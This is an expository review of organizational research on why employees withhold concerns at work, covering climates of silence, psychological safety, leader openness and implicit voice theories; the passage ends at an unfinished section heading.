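# Employee voice and silence: research on why people withhold concerns at work

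## How silence spreads through an organization: the 2000 model and the 2003 interviews

Employee voice means choosing to tell someone with power to act about an idea, problem or concern at work. Employee silence means knowingly withholding one. A nurse who doubts a dosage uses voice by telling the ward manager, but is silent if they carry on without mentioning it. A nurse who never noticed the dosage is doing neither, because they have no concern to withhold. Knoll (2021), in *Silence in Organizations*, also counts as silent a person who agrees aloud but disagrees in private.

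Researchers also divide voice by content into promotive voice, which suggests an improvement, and prohibitive voice, which warns of a problem or harm. *Voice Echoes* (Nieberle and Fladerer, 2025), a review of how managers and colleagues react to people who speak up, notes that warnings can be riskier because listeners may turn defensive and miss the speaker's good intention.

Two beliefs recur in explanations of silence. Psychological safety is the belief that speaking up, asking questions or admitting an error will not bring punishment or humiliation. Futility is the belief that speaking up would change nothing. An employee can feel safe with a manager and still see no point in saying anything, so psychological safety explains only part of silence. Much of the research since 2000 concerns how much of it psychological safety explains.

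In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people unhappy with a firm or a state can leave it (exit) or try to change it (voice). In the same year psychologists described the "mum effect", a general reluctance to pass on bad news because delivering it is uncomfortable. Hierarchy seems to strengthen this effect. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, cite studies in which subordinates withheld bad news from their superiors. Those who wanted promotion or distrusted the boss appeared to withhold the most, though the evidence for this is inconsistent. In 1999 Amy Edmondson's study of work teams linked psychological safety to how teams learn.

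### Morrison and Milliken's model

In a 2000 article in the *Academy of Management Review*, Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken, of New York University's Stern School of Business, asked why most people in many organizations keep quiet about the same problems, rather than why one employee speaks and another does not. They called this organizational silence, meaning silence shared by many members of an organization, as distinct from one person's choice. The paper is theoretical and reports no data. Morrison and Milliken based each link in their model on earlier research on feedback, diversity and group decisions.

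The chain begins with how managers feel about criticism. Most people dislike negative feedback, and in *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter version of the 2000 paper, Morrison and Milliken describe the usual defences: avoiding it, ignoring it, calling it inaccurate, or attacking the credibility of whoever gave it. Managers may have more reason than most to use these defences, because they want to avoid embarrassment and looking incompetent. They judge criticism from subordinates to be less accurate and less legitimate than criticism from above, and more threatening to their power.

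Besides the fear, the model includes three beliefs that managers rarely state: that employees are self-interested and untrustworthy, that top management knows best about anything important, and that agreement is healthy and dissent should be avoided. Morrison and Milliken do not claim that all managers think this way. They expect the beliefs to grow stronger where the top team has worked together for years or differs from the workforce in gender, race, ethnicity or age, where the hierarchy has many levels, and where the firm competes on low cost or has shrinking resources.

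Managers' fears and beliefs then shape how the organization runs. Managers who believe that employees know little and look after themselves see no reason to consult them, so decisions move to the top and nobody sets up surveys or other routes for upward feedback. Day to day, these managers take objections to a reorganization as a sign that the objectors feel threatened or have not understood it, and they get irritated with people who bring bad news. When they do ask for opinions, they ask people who probably agree with them already. Well-meaning employees who are shut out become less committed and less trusting, which seems to confirm what the managers already thought of them.

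A formal channel does not necessarily undo this. *Breaking the Silence Culture*, a cross-national study that draws on the model, reports that in cultures with large differences in power, formal employee involvement is associated with more voice only where employees also see the climate as strongly participative.

Silence becomes collective when employees try together to work out what management's conduct means. If decisions come from the top and managers respond to objections with denial, employees are likely to conclude that speaking up is dangerous, futile, or both. Morrison and Milliken call this shared belief a climate of silence. They expect it to be strongest among people who resemble each other, stay in their jobs and depend on each other's work, since such people talk more. The belief can also be wrong. For example, someone voices dissent and soon afterwards misses an expected promotion.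 Colleagues connect the two events and repeat the story, and soon everyone believes that management punishes critics. Or managers ignore a few comments on one policy, and people conclude that they ignore all comments on everything.

Silence first harms decisions, which draw on fewer viewpoints and face less criticism. Errors last longer, and may grow, because the people who could correct them never hear that something is not working. Top managers may even mistake the silence for consensus. Employees suffer too. Morrison and Milliken give the example of a salesperson who hears every day that customers dislike a product, feels unable to tell superiors, and lives with the strain of acting as if nothing were wrong.

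Their remedies are mostly predictable: asking for feedback regularly, rewarding people who bring risky information, and offering anonymous channels. Where silence has set in, they suggest bringing in new top managers. That advice is in tension with their warning that hiring senior managers from outside can widen the gap between top management and everyone else.

Two figures in the shorter article illustrate the argument but do not test it. In a magazine survey of 845 line managers, only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organization encouraged employees to express opinions openly. The article also reports that 85% of working MBA students had felt unable to speak up about a concern at work, which matches the interviews that the same two researchers published with Patricia Hewlin in 2003.

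### Forty interviews

Milliken and colleagues wanted to learn how employees reason about whether to speak up. They recruited 40 people from four part-time MBA classes at a large urban university. All had full-time jobs, in industries that included consulting, financial services, pharmaceuticals and advertising. The students knew the study was about when people raise problems with those above them, and each volunteer entered a raffle for a restaurant voucher.

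One of the three authors interviewed each person for 25 to 45 minutes. The interviewer first asked general questions, such as whether the person felt comfortable speaking to their boss about problems. The interviewer then asked about a particular incident, including what the issue was, why the person could not speak about it, and what would have happened if they had. The authors then sorted the answers into categories drawn from the transcripts. They agreed 82.5% of the time on the reasons for silence and 99.7% of the time on whether a person had ever felt unable to speak up.

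Of the 40 interviewees, 34 had at some time felt unable to raise an important concern with someone above them. A single occasion was enough to count, so the answers about ordinary working life are more informative. Only 51% were generally comfortable speaking up in their current organization, and 23% said they were not. The rest were comfortable speaking only to certain people or about certain issues, and most of them could discuss their own tasks and projects but not the wider organization.

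Respondents most often stayed silent about the competence or performance of a colleague or boss (37.5%). One consultant said that nobody reported a teammate who spent three hours at the opera one day, because the boss liked him. Problems with organizational processes or performance, along with ideas for improving them, were next at 35%, followed by pay (27.5%), disagreement with company policies or decisions (22.5%), ethics or fairness (20%), the respondent's own career (20%), harassment or abuse (17.5%), and conflict with a coworker (15%). Respondents were therefore silent about much more than wrongdoing, including matters such as workflow.

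Most respondents gave more than one reason, so the shares in the table add up to more than 100%. The head counts are calculated from the percentages.

| What respondents cited | Share of the 40 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of a negative label or image | 30% | 12 |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% | 11 |
| Futility | 25% | 10 |
| Fear of retaliation or punishment | 22.5% | 9 |
| Concern about harm to others | 20% | 8 |
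| Own inexperience, short tenure or low rank | 32.5% | 13 |
| Hierarchical structure or unsupportive culture | 30% | 12 |
| Poor relationship with supervisor | 20% | 8 |

Milliken and colleagues call the fear of a negative label the most frequent reason for silence, but only one more person cited each of the first five reasons than the next. More people pointed to their own inexperience or junior position than to any fear. The researchers treat junior rank as a background condition that makes bad outcomes look more likely, but it may deserve more weight. NYU Stern describes three later studies by Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan, one of them a laboratory experiment, in which a sense of having little power was a key factor in silence.

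Psychological safety concerns harms such as being labeled, damaging relationships and facing retaliation, but people also stay silent because speaking up seems futile or because they want to protect someone else. One man in the entertainment industry said the problem was that his superiors were unable to hear him. Another, at an office supply company, kept quiet so that a predecessor close to retirement would not look bad. Neither man described any danger to himself, so a boss's promise never to punish anyone would have given them little new reason to speak.

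"An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence" acknowledges that its sample was small and relatively young and inexperienced. Older employees might speak more freely, or they might have more to lose and speak less. The answers also depend on recollection, and people may shade such stories to look good. The paper argues that this bias should lead MBA students in the United States to under-report silence, because they probably like to see themselves as able to speak up.

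That reply is a better defense of the count of 34 than of the list of reasons. The eight categories include respectable motives, such as fear of a label and care for a colleague, but omit two less respectable ones, indifference and self-interest. According to Knoll, later researchers found that some employees stay silent because they do not want to get involved, and others because they want to keep a knowledge advantage or avoid extra work. SIOP, the American society for industrial and organizational psychology, cites some evidence that apathy may be more common than fear. The 85% figure is also not an estimate for employees at large, because people who volunteer for a study of speaking up at work may well be people with a story to tell about it.

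### From "troublemaker" to poorer work

Respondents feared words such as "troublemaker", "complainer" and "tattletale" mainly for their consequences. To explain why, Milliken and colleagues draw on Blake Ashforth and Ronald Humphrey's earlier work on labels in organizations. A label puts a person into a category that comes with assumptions, for example that troublemakers are untrustworthy, self-interested and always stirring things up. People who hear the label tend to accept it and interpret the person's later behavior accordingly. If Joe asks a question in a meeting to clarify something, colleagues who have heard that he is a troublemaker think he is causing trouble again.

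In this account, the labelled employee then loses trust, respect and credibility. Ties with colleagues weaken, and invitations to important discussions may stop. The employee struggles to win cooperation or support for a project. Without cooperation, the work gets worse, and promotion becomes less likely. Poorer work further damages the employee's credibility, which leads to more exclusion, and the process is hard to reverse. A woman in financial services described much of this from her own workplace. She said so much there depended on relationships that people with such labels found it very hard to get anything done, and many of them left.

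The employee risks losing social capital, the trust and goodwill that a person can draw on through ties to others. This risk goes beyond the mum effect, because the discomfort of delivering bad news mostly ends with the conversation, while an employee who loses goodwill is still affected on the next project. Silence could therefore persist even under a boss who would never retaliate, since colleagues can do the labelling on their own.

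The 2003 paper describes this part of its argument as speculative theory building, which is fair, because the interviewers asked people what they expected to happen and did not follow anyone who had spoken up. Later studies give the expectation some support. Nieberle and Fladerer cite research in which managers and coworkers responded to people who spoke up by rejecting their ideas, disparaging them or shutting them out. A manager who feels threatened may turn a suggestion down, and the refusal can then lower the speaker's status among colleagues. But the same review also describes how speaking up can raise a person's status in the eyes of a coworker who admires them for it. The 2003 respondents had little occasion to mention admiration, because the interviewers had asked them about times they stayed silent.

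### Is the silence shared?

Of the 34 people who had held back, 26 (76%, though the paper reports 74%) said that colleagues knew of the issue and were also uneasy about raising it. Milliken and colleagues counted a yes only when the respondent offered some evidence, such as coworkers' private remarks, and they coded unsure answers as no.

Respondents also described learning to keep quiet, some from their own experience and others from watching colleagues. When a man at a not-for-profit organization proposed new ideas at a meeting, senior managers looked at him as if he were crazy. He received unkind emails afterwards and became cautious. One woman knew that a colleague had already taken her complaint to the boss, who had told the colleague not to expect any more. She decided that speaking up would get her nowhere and only make her look bad.

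These accounts fit one link in the 2000 model, where employees form a shared view of what happens to people who speak up, but they don't address the other links. Nobody interviewed the respondents' colleagues or managers, so the evidence for each shared silence is one employee's account. The study did not measure managers' fear of feedback or their beliefs about employees, so it cannot show whether either came before the silence. Two of the three interviewers had also written the model, and the interviews ended with a direct question about whether colleagues shared the respondent's unease.

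In 2011, Morrison, Wheeler-Smith and Kamdar published a better test of the shared belief in *Speaking Up in Groups*. They surveyed 253 engineers from 42 work groups in one division of a chemical company in India. Each engineer rated how safe the group's members felt it was to speak up and how capable they felt of doing so effectively. The group leaders separately rated how often each engineer spoke up.

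Members of the same group tended to agree with each other, but average scores varied widely between groups, from 2.86 to 5.79 on a seven-point scale. Engineers spoke up more in groups with more favourable beliefs, even after controlling for each engineer's satisfaction, attachment to the group and personal view of its climate, and for how fair the group thought its leader was. Engineers who felt strongly attached to their group spoke up much more when its beliefs were favourable, while those who felt little attachment said little in any climate.

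So members of a group do share beliefs about speaking up, and these beliefs are associated with how they behave. But the beliefs differed between groups. Morrison and Milliken had traced the climate of silence to top management, and all 42 groups presumably received the same signals from there. Yet some seemed to have a climate of silence while others were extremely supportive of voice. The cause of this difference lay closer to the group, perhaps with its immediate leader or in a past incident that members remembered.

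The survey also has limitations. It was conducted at a single point in time, so staying quiet may have led groups to believe that speaking up was unsafe, rather than the belief leading to the quiet. Beliefs about safety and effectiveness were so closely correlated (0.79) that Morrison and colleagues combined them, so the study cannot separate their effects. And a leader's rating of how much someone speaks up is an indirect measure of how much that person withholds, especially since later research finds that voice and silence have partly separate causes.

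According to Knoll, no one has yet tested the whole sequence from an organization's circumstances, through managers' beliefs and the structures they build, to a climate of silence. Knoll does describe silence as contagious, because when most people keep quiet, anyone who disagrees finds it harder to speak up and the prevailing view looks stronger than it is. One study in Knoll's review shows silence building up over time. Leslie Perlow and Nelson Repenning followed a start-up from its founding until it failed and closed. The founders had brought in new managers to help the firm grow, could not reach agreement with them, and held back their views to protect relationships they thought the firm needed. This silence started at the top and came from a wish to keep the peace, whereas the 2000 model traces silence to managers' contempt for employees.

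Research on how silence spreads is still at an early stage. Amponsah-Asante, Ashleigh and Dawson (2025) write in *The dynamics of organisational silence*, a conference poster on project-based organizations, that no empirical study has examined how organizational silence passes from person to person and lasts. The start-up case is arguably an exception, but there are few others.

*Speaking up, falling silent* (Einola, Hekkala and Nordbäck, 2026), a six-year study of a newly established technology company, is the most direct challenge to the model. The company had a candid climate, and people were expected to speak up. Employees also managed themselves, and some had much clearer roles than others. Voice and silence became unevenly spread across occupational groups that worked apart from each other and divided sharply by gender, and people came to share beliefs about whose knowledge counted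 and whose voice was legitimate. The study covers only one young company, but silence developed there among particular groups alongside open talk, and a survey that averaged the whole workforce could easily have missed it.

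## What leaders' openness changes, and what psychological safety explains

Beliefs about speaking up probably differed between the Indian engineers' groups partly because of their immediate bosses. An employee with a concern would usually have to tell the boss, who also controls the rewards and punishments the employee is worried about.

Detert and Burris (2007), in *Leadership behavior and employee voice*, studied a chain of casual dining restaurants to test how much two kinds of leadership affect whether employees speak up. Managerial openness is behavior that shows managers want input, consider it and sometimes act on it. Transformational leadership is broader. The leader sets out an inspiring vision, models the conduct they expect, and encourages people to work for the group's goals as well as their own. Either might encourage employees to speak up, but a manager can be inspiring about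 a plan without wanting to hear what is wrong with it.

### Two studies in a restaurant chain

The first study surveyed 3,149 restaurant crew members (servers, cooks and hosts), who rated their general manager, how safe it felt to speak up, and how much they spoke up themselves. Crew members who saw their manager as more open reported speaking up more, as did those who saw their manager as more transformational. Both links held after Detert and Burris controlled for job satisfaction, proactive personality (a tendency to take the initiative) and other differences between people.

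The same people gave all of these ratings. Someone who likes the job may give high marks to the manager, the climate and their own contribution, and those ratings will then correlate even if the manager's behavior has no effect on voice. Researchers call this common method bias, and Detert and Burris acknowledge the risk.

Their second study addressed part of the problem. It followed 223 shift managers over ten months and controlled for how much each had spoken up earlier. In effect, it tested whether, among shift managers who started at the same level of voice, those with a more open general manager spoke up more later. This removes much of the influence of a lasting habit of speaking up, or of giving generous ratings, because such a habit should affect both the earlier and later scores. Openness still predicted voice, but transformational leadership no longer did.

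Detert and Burris think this is because openness signals more clearly that voice is welcome, while some transformational behavior can feel confining as well as empowering. An employee who has just heard an inspiring plan for the restaurant may want to contribute to it, or may feel that pointing out a flaw would be disloyal.

The effects were modest. According to *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice*, a summary of the paper on the Psych Safety website, leadership explained an additional 6% of the variance in voice (the spread in people's scores) in the first study and 2% in the second. Without the control for earlier voice, the second figure was 8%. The best estimate for the shift managers may lie between 2% and 8%, because the 8% includes people who would have spoken up under any boss, while the 2% leaves out anything the general manager did to encourage or discourage the shift managers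 before the study began.

Detert and Burris suggest that these small effects may be near the lower bound, because restaurant workers can take their skills to "the store down the street", which limits an unwelcoming boss's power over them. A manager's openness may matter more where skills are specific to one firm or jobs are hard to leave, because employees there have more to lose. This is plausible, but nobody in the study had such a job, so it remains a conjecture.

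Openness was more strongly linked to voice among shift managers whom the general manager rated as better performers. A manager who discourages input may therefore lose more of it from the people best able to contribute. However, the general manager was also the person the shift managers would have to speak up to, and may have rated some of them higher partly because they got on well. One chart in the paper also shows predicted voice falling among poorer performers as transformational leadership rose, but this result is not discussed in the text.

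### How much of the effect runs through safety

Detert and Burris also offered psychological safety as the reason openness might work. They found that it "mediated" the link between openness and voice, meaning that openness went with greater safety, which in turn went with more voice.

As an invented example, suppose each extra point of openness goes with half a point more safety, and each extra point of safety goes with 0.4 points more voice. The link through safety is then 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2 points of voice for each point of openness. If the total link between openness and voice is 0.3 points, the remaining 0.1 doesn't go through safety, and the mediation is partial. If nothing detectable remains, researchers call the mediation full.

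Psychological safety partially mediated the effects of both kinds of leadership in the first study and fully mediated the effect of openness in the second. The second result doesn't rule out a small direct effect of openness, which would be much easier to miss among that study's 223 people than among the first study's 3,149.

Open managers change more than employees' sense of safety. When they act on a suggestion, they also increase perceived impact, the belief that speaking up can change something (the opposite of futility). Detert and Burris tested safety as the intermediate step, but did not test perceived impact. If the two beliefs rise together in restaurants, as they did among the Indian engineers, and a model includes only safety, some of the effect it attributes to safety will be due to perceived impact.

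The measure of safety was also close to the behavior it was meant to explain. Its three statements, adapted from Edmondson's team survey, included "It is safe for me to speak up around here." Someone who rarely speaks up may well disagree with that statement to justify their silence. But the narrow wording makes clear which risk people are rating. Psych Safety reports that Liu and colleagues, in a 2024 review, judged the scale the most rigorous of those they examined, though only 5 of the review's 238 samples had used it.

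### Higher bosses, and bosses who do not ask

Employees also consider leaders above their own boss when they think about speaking up. For *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, Detert and Treviño (2010) conducted 89 interviews at a high-tech multinational, in four units with contrasting scores on the company's own survey about speaking up. When people explained their beliefs about voice, they mentioned leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as their immediate boss. Some of this influence came through stories and policies, but much of it was direct, because senior leaders regularly dealt with junior staff when gathering information, solving problems or allocating resources.

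People's reasons for staying silent depended on the leader's level. Psych Safety's *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* reports that when people talked about their immediate boss, futility outweighed fear by about 1.8 to 1, and they expected the boss to be unable to act. With higher leaders, fear was more common, and people who thought speaking up would be futile expected the leader to be uninterested. Much of the fear was automatic deference to rank rather than a response to anything the leader had done, so it could persist even under an approachable executive.

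An employee with an open supervisor may feel safe and still say nothing, because someone else makes the decision. In this company, the leaders who mattered most were those with the power to resolve a unit's main uncertainties. These were plant directors in manufacturing and divisional leaders in research and development, and they often ranked between top management and the work group.

In *Managing to Stay in the Dark* (2014), Nathanael Fast, Ethan Burris and Caroline Bartel argued that some managers discourage input because they feel insecure about their own competence. In a field study, managers who doubted their managerial competence asked for less input, and their employees spoke up less. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers made some participants feel less capable in a managerial role. Those participants asked for less input, gave harsher judgments of an employee who spoke up,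 and were less willing to implement the employee's idea. Defensiveness about their own ability accounted for the pattern. These findings provide some of the evidence missing from the 2000 model, which had assumed that employee silence originates in managers' fear of negative feedback.

A threatened ego is only one reason managers fail to ask. UNC Executive Development's *Employees Have a Voice*, an article for managers, describes research in which managers avoided asking because they had no authority to act on the answers, or because short-term demands left them no time. Asking leads employees to expect action, so a manager who can't act may prefer not to ask. This matches what Detert and Treviño's interviewees believed about their immediate bosses.

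The same article reports that confident managers often seek less feedback than insecure ones because they believe they are already on the right path. This seems to contradict the 2014 paper, but both findings could be true if self-doubt makes criticism feel threatening and confidence makes it seem unnecessary. The confident managers became the most likely to ask for feedback once they considered what someone else might see that they could not, but that exercise would do little for a manager without the authority to change anything.

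### Why voice and silence are not opposites

Detert and Burris measured voice, and their results can't be read in reverse as an account of silence. Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021) showed in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* that voice and silence can rise and fall separately over many issues, even though a person either raises any single issue or keeps it back.

People who notice more problems have more to raise and more to withhold. Suppose one nurse notices twelve problems in a month, raises seven and keeps five to herself, while a colleague on the same ward notices two, raises one and withholds one. The first nurse will score higher on both voice and silence if a questionnaire asks how often each of them speaks up and how often each withholds something. This may be one reason earlier studies split roughly evenly between finding that voice and silence rise together and finding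 that one falls as the other rises.

Sherf and colleagues combined the results of 162 papers and found a correlation of only -.15 between voice and silence, which means the two share about 2% of their variance. A manager who knows how often someone speaks up can therefore infer almost nothing about how much that person is withholding.

The researchers explain the difference with a theory from personality psychology, in which one brain system responds to possible rewards and another to threats. They treat voice as an attempt to improve things and silence as an attempt to avoid harm, so voice should depend more on perceived impact and silence more on psychological safety. The meta-analysis found this pattern, and Psych Safety's *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* gives the shares.

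| | Perceived impact | Psychological safety |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the predicted variance in voice | 67% | 28% |
| Share of the predicted variance in silence | 11% | 85% |

These percentages are shares of the variance that the predictors explain together, not of all the differences between people. If the predictors together explained 20% of the variance in voice (an invented figure), perceived impact would account for about 13 percentage points and safety for about 6, and the remaining 80% would be due to other things. Similarly, the 85% does not mean that making people feel safe would remove 85% of silence.

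The second study followed employees for six months and found the same pattern, both between people and from month to month. It also tested whether speaking up leads people to believe that it works, and whether staying quiet leads them to believe that speaking up is dangerous. Neither voice nor silence predicted later changes in these beliefs. This is better evidence of causal direction than a single survey, though it cannot rule out effects that take a few days or several years.

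Hao, Zhu and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in *When Is Silence Golden?*, a separate meta-analysis of 168 samples covering 63,134 employees. Factors such as autonomy accounted for much of the explained variance in voice, while factors such as psychological safety accounted for much of it in silence. The two meta-analyses probably share many studies, so the second is not a fully independent confirmation.

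In light of this, safety still seems to be one route from openness to voice in the restaurant studies, but probably not the main one. In a plain-language summary of the 2021 paper, Research Square recommends that managers encourage voice by explaining what happened to each idea and why they dropped the ones they did not use, and reduce silence by protecting people who raise sensitive subjects from backlash.

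The 11% figure looks low, given that a quarter of people in the interviews described in the previous section gave futility as a reason for staying silent. The wording of the questionnaires may partly explain this. Many ask people whether they stay silent for a particular reason, such as fear, and answers about silence out of fear are bound to correlate with answers about safety.

### Silence and burnout

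*Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice* (Lainidi, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of 84 studies with 34,975 participants, provides evidence that questionnaire wording matters. Burnout correlated at .46 with silence when questionnaires asked why people kept quiet, but only at .27 when they asked which topics people kept quiet about. Lainidi and colleagues point out that questions about reasons often have fear or a need for self-protection built into them. The studies used 30 different measures of voice and silence, so some of the apparent differences between the two may come from the measures.

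Overall, employees who withhold more tend to be more burned out (a correlation of .43), and those who speak up more tend to be somewhat less so (-.28). Sherf and colleagues had also found that burnout was more closely related to silence than to voice, but both correlations were weaker, at .32 and -.11. Voice was more strongly related to burnout in the newer, larger set of studies than in theirs.

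Lainidi and colleagues suggest that reducing silence would do more about burnout than increasing voice, but their evidence cannot establish that withholding concerns wears people out. All 84 studies they reviewed were correlational, and they rated none as good quality. The link between silence and emotional exhaustion was also much stronger in the studies rated poor (about .6) than in those rated fair (just under .4). In the only longitudinal study they found, the effects were stronger when burnout came before silence than when silence came first, perhaps because exhausted people have no energy left for an awkward conversation.

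### Warnings depend more on safety than suggestions do

The 2021 figures combine suggestions with warnings, but psychological safety does not matter equally for both. In *Psychological Antecedents of Promotive and Prohibitive Voice*, Liang, Farh and Farh (2012) studied 239 employees in China in two waves. Employees reported their own beliefs, and their supervisors rated how much each of them spoke up. This avoids the main weakness of the first restaurant study, in which the same people did both.

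The study compared psychological safety with two other beliefs: feeling obliged to bring about constructive change, and feeling like a capable and valued member of the organization. All three were linked to more voice of both kinds, but safety was the strongest predictor of prohibitive voice, while felt obligation was a strong predictor of promotive voice. HKUST (2013), one author's university, reports that safety and felt obligation also reinforced each other, so safety was more closely linked to voice among people who felt a duty to improve things. Employees who feel safe but have no such sense of duty may have little reason to speak up.

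Sherf and colleagues argue that perceived impact should matter for warnings too, because someone who takes a personal risk to protect the group is still trying to change something. The Chinese study found that safety matters more for warnings than for suggestions, but this does not contradict their argument, because the study did not compare safety with perceived impact.

Employees may have good reason to be more careful with warnings than with suggestions. According to Psych Safety's summary of Morrison's 2023 review, giving a warning makes the speaker more anxious, while making a suggestion makes them prouder. Chamberlin, Newton and LePine (2017), in *A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms*, found that people who make suggestions tend to have better job performance and people who give warnings tend to have worse. Managers may be giving lower ratings to employees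 who bring bad news, or people in badly run workplaces may have more to warn about and more trouble doing their jobs well.

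## Unspoken rules about speaking up: the 2011 study of implicit voice theories

Psychological safety and perceived impact are judgments about a particular workplace, so a better boss should improve both. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) tried to explain silence that these judgments did not seem to account for. Some employees kept quiet even when they had chances to speak, and they withheld complaints as well as suggestions that would have helped the company.

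Detert and Edmondson used implicit voice theories to explain why employees withhold concerns. These are taken-for-granted beliefs about when speaking up at work is risky or inappropriate. An employee can bring such a belief to a new job and apply it to a boss who has given no reason for it.

### Following a rule without weighing it

Suppose an analyst in a meeting notices that a forecast counts one customer twice. She might weigh the costs and benefits of speaking up by considering how her manager usually takes corrections and whether the error is large enough to matter. But if she relies on an implicit theory, she sees that her manager's boss is in the room and stays silent without weighing anything.

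*A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate* (Knoll, Neves and colleagues, 2021) describes an implicit theory as an "if-then" link between a kind of person, such as someone in authority, and a way of behaving. With repetition, the link becomes automatic and people stop testing it. This saves effort, but they may then react in the old way to a new boss who is quite different.

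A belief can be implicit in this sense even when the person is conscious of it. The analyst might readily agree that nobody should correct a manager in front of a director, but not realize that this belief kept her quiet. Researchers can therefore measure the beliefs with a questionnaire, but agreement with a statement doesn't show how a person uses it. Someone who has watched several critics lose promotions, and has thought hard about it, will give the same answer as someone who has never thought about it. Knoll and colleagues suggest adding response-time tests for decisions made on the spot. Slower decisions, such as whether to mention a problem in a report, would need tests of how the belief biases deliberate thinking.

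### The five beliefs

One of the five beliefs is that managers identify with the current way of doing things, so they take criticism of a process as criticism of themselves. For example, a warehouse worker who sees a faster way to sort returns might say nothing because the supervisor designed the current system. This belief could explain why people hold back even friendly suggestions, since any improvement implies that something was wrong before.

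People may also believe that they need solid data or a solution before they raise an issue. For example, a technician who hears an odd noise from a pump but can't identify the cause might decide to wait. This belief may particularly discourage early warnings, because people often notice that something is wrong well before they can prove it or fix it.

Employees who believe they should not bypass the boss think it disloyal to challenge or expose a manager in front of more senior people. For example, a team member might tell a visiting director that a project is going fine and leave the boss to mention the delay. A similar belief is that employees should take ideas to the boss privately first, to avoid embarrassing the boss in public. A teacher who spots a clash in the new timetable during a staff meeting might wait to tell the head privately, and the head may send the timetable to parents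 before then.

Both beliefs can seem like good manners, since neither rules out speaking up altogether. But someone who holds both can raise a concern only in private with the boss. If the boss ignores the concern or has no power to act on it, it goes no further.

Finally, people believe that speaking up harms their careers. An accountant who finds repeated errors in expense claims waits until after the annual review to mention them because she expects that raising them sooner would lower her rating. This belief is the closest of the five to low psychological safety, but it is broader. Psychological safety usually describes a particular team or workplace, while one statement in the questionnaire is about getting ahead "in today's world".

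In all five beliefs, the danger comes from managers. Knoll and colleagues point out that coworkers can also pressure people to keep quiet, as the 2003 interviewees' fear of being labeled suggests, and the questionnaire does not cover this.

### The four studies

The first study used interviews at a large multinational high-tech company. Edmondson's *The importance of psychological safety*, published in HR Magazine, reports that more than 230 employees from all levels, regions and functions were interviewed. They described times when they had and had not spoken up to their managers or to people higher in the company. In thousands of pages of transcripts, the two researchers found a few beliefs that many interviewees seemed to share.

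Those beliefs might have been peculiar to one company, so the second study used a survey to test how general they were. In the third and fourth studies, Detert and Edmondson turned the five beliefs into a questionnaire, with four statements for each. They showed that it measured something different from existing questionnaires (discriminant validity) and that it improved the prediction of silence when the model already contained other known causes (incremental validity). Knoll and colleagues describe those other causes as traits, attitudes and context factors.

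Detert and Edmondson combined the five beliefs into one overall score because all five share the assumption that speaking up to authority is risky or inappropriate. They reported reliability only for the complete scale. The 2011 study therefore supports the beliefs as a set better than it supports any one of them, and it gives little basis for telling a company that its problem is the belief that employees need solid data before speaking up.

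### How much the beliefs add

Knoll and colleagues surveyed 696 employees in 129 teams at 67 organizations in Portugal, using a shortened questionnaire with two statements for each belief. They also asked whether people had stayed silent about problems at work in the past six weeks, either from fear or because they thought nothing would change.

The study's starting model contained gender, time in the job, team and organization size, the team's average rating of its manager's openness, and the organization's climate for speaking up. It explained about 12% of the variance in fearful silence and 25% in resigned silence. Adding the five beliefs raised these figures to 27% and 34%.

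Some of the gain may arise because the two sets of questions overlap in wording, a problem that also affects other questionnaires about reasons for silence, and because the same people answered both sets. The model also left out each employee's own view of the manager, as distinct from the team's average, though this probably matters less. Among members of the same team, the correlation between the beliefs and fearful silence was .30. Judging from the paper's other correlations, it would fall only to about .26 if everyone had the same view of the manager. For resigned silence, it would fall from .23 to about .17.

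The averages from Portugal fit the puzzle that Detert and Edmondson began with. On a seven-point scale, teams rated their managers' openness fairly high, at 5.3, yet their agreement with the five beliefs averaged 4.2, slightly above the midpoint. Reported silence averaged only about 2.6, so many people who half-accepted the rules apparently spoke up anyway or had nothing to raise in those six weeks.

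The Portuguese results also cast some doubt on treating the beliefs as a single attitude. Among members of the same team, only three of the five beliefs contributed strongly to the overall score: that speaking up harms careers, that bosses identify with current practice, and that nobody should bypass the boss. The shortened questionnaire may explain this. But one belief may also be enough to keep a person silent, as Knoll and colleagues suggest, in which case an average of all five would understate its effect.

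### Where the beliefs come from, and whether they change

Detert and Edmondson proposed that people learn implicit voice theories from experience with authority at home, at school and in sports teams, long before they have a manager. A child who is benched for arguing with a coach may still hesitate to challenge a boss twenty years later. This is plausible, but as of 2021 no longitudinal study had followed these beliefs as they formed.

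The 2011 paper contains a hint that current bosses matter less than one might expect. Employees' memories of their leaders' behavior had only a small effect on their later beliefs about speaking up, and those beliefs did not explain why employees with more open leaders were less silent.

In a Harvard doctoral dissertation, *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work*, Glassenberg (2012) tested whether emotion could shift these beliefs. In one experiment, participants' beliefs stayed generally stable after they received prompts designed to activate anger or fear. Survey answers therefore probably don't just reflect a person's mood that day. But the effect of a brief emotion is little evidence of how several years under a different boss would change these beliefs.

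A second experiment presented a written scenario together with faces that looked more or less dominant. The beliefs did not predict who would speak up. After further analysis, Glassenberg concluded that the scenario had measured willingness to help instead. That may be right, but the explanation came after the prediction had failed. In the third study, conducted in four organizations, the beliefs predicted withholding even after accounting for personality and context, and they helped explain why people who dislike conflict withhold more.

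Glassenberg also found that scores did not cluster by team, and inferred that the workplace has little effect on them. Knoll and colleagues, however, found that about 23% of the variation in the beliefs lay between teams, and that teams with more open managers held the beliefs less strongly. They detected no effect of the organization's general climate.

The samples may explain part of the disagreement. The Portuguese organizations contributed about two teams each on average and came from industries as different as hospitality, finance and health, so some of the difference between teams may reflect differences between employers or occupations. Four organizations would have less of this variation. Similar people may also join or leave the same team. Because the Portuguese survey took place at a single time, it cannot show that an open manager changed anyone's beliefs, and the weak effect over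 time in the 2011 paper is a reason for caution.

Research on other implicit theories offers some evidence that change is possible. Knoll and colleagues cite a study in which workshops on how learning changes the brain led more people to believe that intelligence can grow. In another, beliefs about romantic destiny were less stable among people who had been through a stressful event in a relationship. Beliefs about bosses may also respond to teaching and striking events, but neither study tested this.

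### Are the beliefs accurate?

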